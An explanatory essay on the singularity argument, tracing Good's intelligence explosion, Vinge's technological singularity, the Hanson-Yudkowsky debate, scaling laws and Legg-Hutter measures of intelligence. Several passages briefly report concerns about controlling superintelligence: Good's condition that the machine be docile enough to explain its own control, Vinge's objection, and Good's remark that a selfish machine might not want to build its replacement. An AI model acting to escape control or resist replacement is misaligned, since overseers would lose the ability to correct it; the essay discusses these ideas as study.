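# The singularity argument: why understanding intelligence could have sudden and extreme effects

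## What does the singularity argument claim?

The singularity argument is that machines could become far more intelligent than humans, perhaps quickly, with extreme consequences for the world. It rests on the premises that intelligence is a natural phenomenon people can come to understand and engineer, and that human intelligence is an early and imperfect instance of it. The British statistician I. J. Good stated the core of the argument in a single paragraph in the 1960s. About two decades later, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge supplied the word "singularity", which has since been used for several ideas about the future, not all of which are compatible.

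### Good's ultraintelligent machine

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Most later writers date the paper to 1965, but Good dated the first draft to April 1963 and the final version to May 1964, in a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. Good had worked with Alan Turing on German naval ciphers during the Second World War, and by the mid-1960s he held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the nearby Atlas Computer Laboratory.

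An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He did not spell out the repetition that makes this an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) describes a sequence in which one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including building its successor.

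Much of this follows from the definition, since a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. The definition doesn't settle whether anyone will build such a machine, or whether each better designer will find improvements as large as the previous ones. The argument only requires a machine that excels at designing AI, even if it is bad at other intellectual tasks, such as writing poetry.

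Good's earlier versions of the argument required a less capable machine. In the 1959 report *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the machine only had to be "good enough" for people to use it to design a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably match a baby, and for a small further cost "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive" Good meant progress far faster than in any science before, but not infinitely fast.

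Good attached a condition to the 1960s version of the argument that many people drop when they repeat it. The ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is odd because the machine itself is supposed to supply the method of control, so people would have to trust its advice before they had any other way to control it. Researchers now study this problem as part of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers ends his quotation of Good just before the condition. Vinge included it and objected that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good had recognized the danger in 1959, when he wrote that the outcome might be a utopia or the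 extermination of the human race. He opened the 1960s paper by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early.

### Vinge and the limits of prediction

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In the passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he compares the coming change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The comparison is about our inability to predict what comes next, since at the centre of a black hole "our ability to predict the future would break down", according to Stephen Hawking, whom the Long Now Foundation quotes.

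The full statement came ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) claimed that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human, and that people would then have to discard their models because "a new reality rules". Forecasts about technology depend on predicting what people will think of next, so they lose their basis once something smarter does the inventing. Vinge distinguished his claim from an earlier remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in history. Von Neumann was referring to very fast progress, whereas Vinge considered a mind smarter than ours to be the essential element.

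Vinge also expected the change to be fast, by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought superhuman minds would have the same kind of advantage over us. He named four ways they might arise: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a better sort of mind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never arrive at one human insight.

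Vinge did not hold strictly to his own metaphor. In the same essay, he guesses about what could follow the singularity, including the possibility of human extinction. I think this is to the essay's credit, because the claim that our present models will fail is much easier to defend than the claim that nobody can know anything.

### Three schools

By 2007, people were using the word "singularity" so loosely that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and its risks, tried to sort out its meanings in a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) blog. He found three schools of thought.

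Accelerating change is the view that technological progress keeps speeding up because each advance helps produce the next. In its strong form, the view holds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can extend to predict when a given technology will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this view. According to the forum LessWrong, he predicts that the singularity will occur in 2045.

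The event horizon is Vinge's view, and Yudkowsky illustrated its strong form with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. By the same reasoning nobody can predict what a smarter-than-human mind will do. (The example cuts both ways. A beginner who cannot guess a single one of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will beat him.)

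Good and Yudkowsky hold the intelligence explosion view. If people used brain-computer interfaces to become smarter, they would probably use the extra intelligence to design better interfaces. In the strong form of this view, the process works like a nuclear chain reaction, where each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and it reaches superintelligence before it meets a physical limit.

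Yudkowsky concluded that the modest versions of the three views support one another, while the strong versions tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. If the strong event-horizon view is right, no such prediction is possible. If the strong intelligence-explosion view is right, the forecast progress is far too slow, because the minds doing the research would by then be running at the speed of transistors.

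The schools are more useful for classifying claims than for classifying people, because one person can make claims from more than one school. Vinge based his timetable on steady hardware progress, which belongs to the accelerating change school. He also expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter timescales, which is Good's intelligence explosion.

### The terms

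In the singularity argument, intelligence means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. This definition is about performance, so it leaves open whether a machine is conscious or truly understands anything. Chalmers sets those questions aside because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

A narrow system, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, performs well on a small range of tasks, sometimes better than any human. A general system performs well across many unrelated tasks, including new ones. Human-level AI is roughly as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. This standard is loose because a machine's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. Superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual domains. It is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine, which exceeds them in all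 domains.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. The "self" is a little misleading, because the AI may be building a new system from scratch. Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead. Ord uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon taper off. An intelligence explosion is a rapid and accelerating rise in machine intelligence driven by recursive self-improvement.

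"Singularity" has two senses that people often confuse. The technological singularity is the proposed period when intelligence above the human level changes the world faster or further than people can foresee. A mathematical singularity is a point in time at which a quantity in a model grows without bound. Chalmers quotes an example from Yudkowsky's early writing, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, who are AI programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which adds up to four years, and by then the model contains infinitely many doublings. Ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling every two years, has no such singularity because the quantity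 is finite at every date.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Some limit would stop the growth first, though the model might describe events well for a long time before that. A technological singularity doesn't require infinite growth. Chalmers uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion itself, whether or not growth is infinite.

### Five claims

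Good's paragraph leaves several of its assumptions unstated. Written out, the whole argument comes to five claims.

1. Intelligence has principles that people can discover, or at least exploit. Good believed that builders would have to learn more about the brain or human thought, and the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* records his guess that the first such machine would use "vast artificial neural circuitry".
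2. Humans are far from the limit of possible intelligence.
3. Machines can cross the range of human ability and go on. In 1962 Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling that would prevent this.
4. Improvement feeds on itself, so that smarter machines produce still smarter ones. Chalmers later turned this step into a formal argument. Its pace depends on the generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes, and on how far diminishing returns set in, meaning that each further unit of effort yields less improvement than the one before. It may also depend on compute, the amount of computation available for training, running or experimenting with AI systems.
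5. Greater intelligence has very large effects on the world. Good expected medicine to make giant strides every month. A recent version, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), is that AI able to accelerate research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years.

Some of these claims depend on others. If machines can go beyond the human range, then humans were not at the limit, and somebody must have found or stumbled on principles good enough to build with. The reverse does not follow, since there could be a great deal of room above human intelligence that machines never reach. In Vinge's description of how this might look, engineers fail to automate the complexity of hardware design, the performance curves level off, and the world ends up with very powerful computers in which nothing ever "wakes up". Good thought that if machines did turn out to have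 a ceiling, the main hope for an explosion in science would lie with specially bred human geniuses. Each improvement might then still lead to more, without a superintelligent machine.

Machines might also surpass people without an intelligence explosion. If ordinary research keeps producing better systems at a steady pace, and AI contributes too little to speed it up much, superintelligence would arrive gradually, perhaps over decades. It could still transform or endanger the world. Alternatively, AI might speed up its own improvement at first, but the effect could fade. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably will not cause an intelligence explosion, yet his paper treats the process as a possible source of extreme danger. These views are consistent, because he doubts how strongly each improvement speeds up further improvement but takes the effects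 very seriously.

The effects could also be disappointing. An editor's note at the end of Good's 1962 essay suggests that some scientific problems might remain unsolved for a very long time, even with a very capable artificial intelligence. Even a brilliant machine might have to wait for something it cannot speed up.

Other writers have divided the argument differently. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defended three claims: there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI follows through an intelligence explosion, and the result would be enormously harmful or beneficial depending on whether people control it. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic, describes a hypothesis in which machines improve themselves, their intelligence grows at a rapidly accelerating rate, and this leads to a fundamental break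 in human history. Both versions include a claim about speed. Speed is better treated as a separate claim, because evidence that machines could surpass human intelligence is little evidence of how fast they would do so, and neither fact would settle how much the world would change.

None of the five claims sets a date. Every date in this literature depends on a further assumption, usually about hardware. Vinge extended the hardware trend and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but none was built. Chalmers thought the bottleneck was software, which had no similar trend to extend, and said only "within centuries".

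## Can science understand intelligence, and must it do so before machines surpass people?

The first of the five claims is that intelligence has principles that people can discover, or at least exploit. People can exploit a principle without understanding it. They brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was, and a company might build a very capable machine without knowing why it works. So the claim has a strong form, in which a science of intelligence leads to the machines, and a weak form, in which people build the machines first and explain them later, if at all.

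### The case for a science of intelligence

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* argues that intelligence is a natural phenomenon like any other. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote it as an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that many philosophers and scientists once believed in vitalism, the doctrine that physics and chemistry could never account for living things. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin was still writing of a "vital principle" beyond physical forces, but biologists later explained life without one. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people often mistake their own ignorance for a property of what they don't understand.

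This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says science can't explain a subject, but it is a weaker guide to what the explanation will look like. The explanation of life turned out to have a fairly compact core, in chemistry and natural selection, and also a vast amount of detail that biologists are still working through.

They next argue that intelligence has regularities, which suggest that there are principles to discover. Fire burns in similar ways in many places, so an ancient observer could have guessed that there was something to understand. Last week's winning lottery numbers show no such pattern. Intelligence is more like fire, because the genes that gave people brains able to chip handaxes also gave them brains able to invent farming, guns and nuclear reactors, though no ancestor ever needed a reactor. A bee's brain, by contrast, lets it build hives but not dams. If neuroscientists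 had found a separate brain area for every human skill, they could reasonably have suspected that intelligence has no general principles.

Individual minds have regularities too. Some people with amnesia tell the same joke, word for word, again and again. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the brain is repeating a calculation that gives the same result despite small changes in the surroundings, and that somebody could in principle trace that calculation.

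They rely most on the argument that researchers already understand part of the subject. Programmers wrote Deep Blue by hand, so anyone can inspect a piece of its code and see what it does. Several questions about reasoning that sound too philosophical to settle also have exact answers, including what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, what it means for evidence to fit a hypothesis, and how much fit makes up for a given amount of complexity.

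### Weighing hypotheses

Bayesian updating is a rule for changing your mind by the right amount. You start with the odds between two hypotheses before you see the evidence, and multiply them by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. If it rains on 80% of days when the forecast says rain and on 20% of other days, seeing rain multiplies the odds that the forecast said rain by four.

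The rule doesn't determine the starting odds. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a general solution, now called Solomonoff induction. It treats every hypothesis as a computer program that predicts the data. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of producing that exact program by tossing a coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. The method then updates all the weights on the evidence and combines the programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

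Suppose you see twenty digits that alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. The source might be alternating, or it might be tossing a fair coin for each digit. Say the alternating program takes 10 bits and the coin program takes 5. (Real programs would be longer, but only the difference in length affects the odds.) The alternating program's weight never changes because it predicts each digit with certainty, while the coin program's weight halves with every digit because it gives each one a probability of one half.

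| Digits seen | Weight of "alternates" | Weight of "coin" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻⁵ | 32 to 1 for the coin |
| 5 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰ | even |
| 20 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻²⁵ | 32,768 to 1 for alternation |

The coin starts ahead because it is simpler, but after five digits the other program's better fit has made up for its extra length. A program that stores the twenty digits and prints them would also fit perfectly. But it needs 20 bits for the digits and, say, 5 for the instruction to print, so its weight is 2⁻²⁵ and it loses by the same margin as the coin.

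Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of someone who explains lightning by a neighbour's witchcraft instead of Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. "She's a witch" is shorter than the equations in English, but it does badly as a program. A witch who could do anything is compatible with every outcome and makes none of them likely. To predict what lightning will do, the program would have to specify her mind and plans, which takes far more code than the equations.

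Solomonoff proved that if the data come from any process a computer could simulate, these predictions converge on the correct probabilities. But no machine can carry out the method in full, because it requires running every possible program, and no general procedure can identify all the ones that never stop. The theory defines ideal prediction but offers very little help with finding a good short program in reasonable time, which is most of the difficulty. It also doesn't cover how to choose actions. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there are general principles, but someone who had mastered all of them would still not know how to build a machine that recognises a cat.

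### One secret or many tools

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby thought intelligence came from many specialized programs, with no central secret to find. *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015) states the law that a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. Tooby argued that evolution therefore built the mind by bundling "idiot savants", each good at its own subject, such as faces, contagion or the movement of objects. The hard engineering problem is getting these programs to work together. They need common formats to share information, and rules about which program should take charge. For example, when Tooby was halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, his terror of falling conflicted with his need to keep climbing to safety.

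On this view, science can still understand intelligence. Tooby wanted researchers to map the programs one by one, and he thought evolution had tried only a tiny part of what is possible. But he denied that there was a master algorithm to discover, or that intelligence would appear once people put enough transistors together.

That denial has held up poorly. The no-free-lunch theorem supports something like Tooby's law, because it shows that no learning method can do well on completely arbitrary data. But real data are far from arbitrary, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Images, sounds and text share statistical patterns, including a layered structure in which small parts make up larger ones, and this partly explains why one learning method can handle all of them. The general method may still produce a bundle of specialised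 tools inside the trained system, so Tooby could be right about what a finished mind contains even if he was wrong about how many ideas it takes to make one.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued over how many ideas were needed in a late 2008 exchange of blog posts, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities.) Hanson used Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and by 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if a few key insights could set off runaway improvement, Engelbart's team should have pulled far ahead of everyone else. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation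 was that tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In a 2010 post he compared minds to cities. He argued that nobody worries about a genius discovering the deep theory of cities and taking over the world with a perfect one, because a city's success depends on a great many details.

Hanson framed his disagreement with Yudkowsky as one about architecture, the most basic and least modular features of a system, and content, the many small pieces that fill it. He thought content mattered more, so he defended Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team typed common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky dismissed most of what Cyc contained as "fake knowledge". He argued that almost nothing would connect it to the world if you replaced its English words with random symbols. He saw intelligence as the ability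 to learn many things, and thought this ability depended on architecture, which he said was "mostly about deep insights".

The number of insights needed affects who gets ahead and how fast. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each making a system twice as effective, would multiply its power by about a million. He thought even this would fall far short of what one project would need to take over the world. A thousand insights worth 1.4% each would also give a factor of about a million. With twenty large insights, one team could double its lead with a single discovery and keep it secret. With a thousand small ones, no discovery is worth much alone, hundreds of teams find them, and everyone improves at a similar pace. When Hanson complained that powerful insights had been rare in AI so far, Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist and whether anyone will find them soon are separate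 questions.

### What happened to the two predictions

Yudkowsky saw support for his side in AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released in 2017. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he stressed that the program played better because it had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow systems. His reply is fair, since Go has fixed rules and a computer can generate as many practice games as training requires.

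Language models are a harder case for Yudkowsky, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a forum review written when GPT-4 was new, checked the debate's predictions one by one. Yudkowsky was plainly right about Cyc. Hanson was right that projects would converge on shared architectures, so that an improvement made in one place would help everywhere else. Hanson also did better on computing power, because Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a roughly human-level mind. The reviewer also leaned towards Hanson on the number of insights needed, partly because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on its predecessor.

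Direct measurements are better evidence than one remark about one model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from small language models, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but the combined changes gave a 7.9-fold gain.

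Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the move from LSTMs, networks that read text in sequence and carry a running memory, to transformers, which let each word in a passage draw directly on the others. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. This looks like clear evidence that deep insights matter.

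But the gain depended on how much compute was used. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to a factor of 77 at the compute levels of 2017, and to several hundred by 2023. These later figures are uncertain because the largest models in their experiments had under 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than the models they extrapolated to. If the figures are roughly right, a single idea delivered most of the progress without causing a sudden jump, because its benefits grew as developers bought more hardware. Rivals could also use the idea. Yudkowsky was closer to right about how concentrated the important insights are, and Hanson about how gradually their effects are felt.

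In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that examples of large innovations making a big difference to a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. The transformer seems to be one such innovation, though that doesn't mean there are many more to come.

### Building without understanding

Good believed that builders had more to learn about the brain or human thought, so he spent much of his paper on a theory of how groups of neurons might store meanings. But in the introduction he allowed that they might not need a detailed knowledge of meaning. An artificial neural network would "largely take care of it", learning from positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does, provided its designers used speculation, theory and experiment to choose good parameters. His account of how the machine would learn has held up better than his requirement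 that the designer understand thought.

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky attacked the idea of building AI without understanding intelligence. He compared people who tried it to alchemists, who memorised what acids did without realising that they lacked an understanding of chemistry. He mocked a plan to buy as much computing power as a brain has and run the best available neural networks on it. He conceded that copying the brain, or simulating evolution on a vast computer, would work eventually. Hanson was just as dismissive of feeding raw data into the right architecture, which he called "pure fantasy".

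Developers then did something very close to what both men had ruled out. A modern language model starts as a network whose parameters have random values. The training program gives it a stretch of text and has it predict what comes next. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was. For each parameter, the program calculates which direction of change would reduce the loss and moves the parameter a small step that way. It then repeats the process on more text. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L, where θ is the parameters, η is the step size and ∇L is the slope of the loss. The network learned Hanson's content from the text, so nobody had to type it in as separate facts.

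The builders understand this procedure completely and can read every number in the finished network, but they mostly cannot say why a trained network gives one answer and not another. Simon and colleagues argue that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, since nothing about the process is hidden. Even for the much simpler task of telling dogs from cats by the brightness of the pixels, nobody knows how to write down a formula, which is why people use training.

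A particular network may have no short explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the machinery behind one behaviour could be scattered over a thousand places in a language model. They don't think this makes intelligence impossible to understand, and they again compare it to fire. Nobody can look at a log and predict which ember will float off first, but people know what fire is and how to control it.

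### Scaling laws

Researchers can predict some things about a network they cannot explain. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's loss on new text to its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute spent on training. When a developer increases compute and shares it well between the other two, the law has roughly the form

L = E + A / Cᵇ

where L is the loss, C is compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute would get below, and A and b are numbers fitted to experiments. Take b = 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times the compute then removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Halving it takes about a million times the compute. These are steep diminishing returns, but they are predictable, so a company can train several small models and forecast how a large one will turn out before paying for it.

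The forecast covers only the model's average error, so the company can't use it to predict which new tasks the model will be able to do or whether it will be truthful. Simon and colleagues write that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent b. Proposed explanations involve patterns in the data or the way networks store features, and details of the architecture and training method may also matter.

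Two recent papers try to explain neural scaling laws through the statistics of language. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, the observation that a few words are very common and most are rare, with frequencies that follow a power law. From this it derives how the number of different words grows as a text gets longer, and then how the information in the text grows. Combining this growth with limits on data, parameters and compute gives a scaling law. The derivation doesn't explain why the information in natural language should grow this way.

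Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted actual exponents. They used two measurements of a body of text: how quickly the statistical link between two tokens (words or pieces of words) fades with the distance between them, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the reader sees more of the preceding text. A formula with no adjustable numbers turns these into an exponent. The predictions closely matched the results of training two types of language model from scratch on two very different sets of text. The theory covers the case where the amount of data limits a model, which is only part of what a developer wants to know. Still, earlier theories had not predicted an exponent from measurements of the text alone for a modern language model trained on natural language.

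### Towards a theory of deep learning

Simon and colleagues expect these pieces to grow into a theory they call learning mechanics. Like the physics of gases, it would describe overall quantities rather than individual parameters. They compare scaling laws with the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which people found by measurement and explained later.

One of their examples shows what such an explanation looks like. The loss can be pictured as a landscape, with training as a series of steps downhill. In a simple bowl with curvature λ, each step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last and training should diverge. When researchers trained real networks on the full dataset at each step, the curvature climbed to about 2/η and then stayed there. Theorists have since worked out that it stays there because overshooting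 pushes the network towards flatter ground, but nobody can fully explain why the curvature climbs to that level.

There is plenty of reason to doubt that science can understand intelligence. Researchers have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades, and the systems they can solve exactly are primitive compared with a language model. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent, that experiments on them are cheap, and that partial theories are useful long before a complete one exists. They also consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do, but think human scientists working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs. This is their least secure answer because it depends on how quickly AI gets better at theoretical research.

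### Does understanding have to come first?

Machines can become very capable without anyone understanding them. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, and current AI systems show that training can achieve a great deal with very little understanding. People also built steam engines before they had thermodynamics. The singularity argument therefore depends only on the weak form of its first claim. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this about their own argument, since they think a superintelligence could kill everyone even if no human could ever comprehend it.

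Understanding can still speed up progress, as the better rule for dividing compute did. An earlier scaling law had called for putting too much compute into larger models and too little into data, partly because it was based on measurements of small networks. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the corrected rule had raised efficiency 3.7-fold by 2023. Theory also lets developers choose the step size on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Neither gain is enormous, but a mature theory might offer much larger ones, and a laboratory that had it before its rivals would be in roughly the position Yudkowsky described in 2008.

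The strongest argument for understanding intelligence is safety. In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky's main complaint about AI that its builders don't understand was that, even if it worked, they would have no grounds for expecting a good outcome. Simon and colleagues make the milder point that it is difficult to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe. They hope learning mechanics will give firmer foundations to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find out what the parts of a trained network do and so far depends largely on human judgement.

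But one kind of understanding can't replace another. Simon and colleagues liken learning mechanics, their own subject, to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology. They place learning mechanics furthest from psychology. A developer could therefore learn to predict a model's loss very accurately, and use that knowledge to build a much stronger model, without learning any more about how either model would behave.

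## Can minds be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

The second and third claims of the singularity argument are that intelligence far above the human level is possible and that machines can reach it. "Above" suggests a single scale that ranks every mind, with mice near the bottom, people further up and superintelligence higher still. But a chess computer is hard to place on such a scale, because it beats everyone at chess and can do nothing else.

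### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at DeepMind, tried to define a scale for every possible mind. They started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and chooses actions. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
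- μ is an environment, the rule that determines what the agent observes next and how much reward it gets. In one example, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent wins them both if it correctly guesses how many will land heads.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The reward represents the goal, so the formula needs no separate symbol for goals. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which keeps V between 0 and 1.
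- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, as in Solomonoff induction.
- Σ means adding up the results for every allowed environment that a computer could simulate.
- Υ(π), a Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

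There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, even though a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next.

The resulting scale extends far above and below people. A random agent scores low because it misses even the simplest patterns. A slightly better agent keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats that action. Legg and Hutter rank this crude learner above Deep Blue, since it earns some reward in a huge number of environments while Deep Blue can only play chess. An agent that remembers its last two actions does better still, because it can learn, for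 example, that an environment gives reward only when the agent alternates between "up" and "down". An agent that also plans ahead will climb a playground slide for the ride down, while a short-sighted one would stay at the bottom for a small reward.

No agent can score higher than AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI uses Solomonoff induction to weigh every environment it might be in, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, and nobody can calculate Υ exactly because no general procedure finds the shortest program. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

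### How the weights decide the winner

Suppose there are only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A narrow system gets all the available reward in the first and none in the others. A broad system gets half the available reward in each.

| Environment | Weight | Narrow system | Broad system |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
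| **Weighted total** | | **0.5** | **0.4375** |
| **Total with the weights reversed** | | **0.125** | **0.4375** |

The narrow system scores higher, which is odd for a measure of general ability. If the weights are reversed, so that the first environment counts for 1/8 and the third for 1/2, the broad system scores much higher, even though neither system has changed. The narrow system scores higher whenever its one environment has more than half of the total weight.

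The weights depend on the reference machine, which amounts to a choice of programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very simple environment, and Deep Blue looks much cleverer. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, but even two bits can change a weight fourfold, which is enough to produce the reversal in the table. Legg and Hutter knew about this problem but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, provided the reference machine was simple.

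Leike and Hutter (2015) found in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky or malicious choice of reference machine can make even AIXI misbehave drastically. They concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". This was a large concession from Hutter, who co-invented the measure, because *Universal Intelligence* had listed objectivity among its virtues.

Even with an agreed reference machine, the weights are hard to defend. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, though almost all environments take more. Skill at anything as complicated as running a company would hardly affect the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects using Occam's razor to justify the weights. Simplicity may be a good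 reason to believe a hypothesis, but it is a strange reason to care more about success in one environment than in another.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. A third system that scored 1, 0.5 and 0.5 in the table would do at least as well as each of the others in every environment and better in some, so it would rank above both under any positive weights. The choice of weights can only change how two systems rank if each does better than the other in some environment. That is usually the case, but a sufficiently capable machine might do at least as well as other systems in every environment.

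### The case against a single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks ranking minds by intelligence is a mistake. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he asks readers to rank eight animals, among them a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, from least to most intelligent. There is no scientific evidence of such an order. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but the rest of its mind is dim by our standards. Kelly concludes that intelligence is a combination of many kinds of thinking and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

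This conclusion is too strong. Kelly shows that many pairs of minds have no clear order, but that doesn't mean no pair can be ranked. He also predicts that AI systems will exceed us in many dimensions but that no single system will outperform us at everything we do. If that prediction is meaningful, so is the idea of a machine smarter than humans, because such a machine would be one that does outperform us at everything we do.

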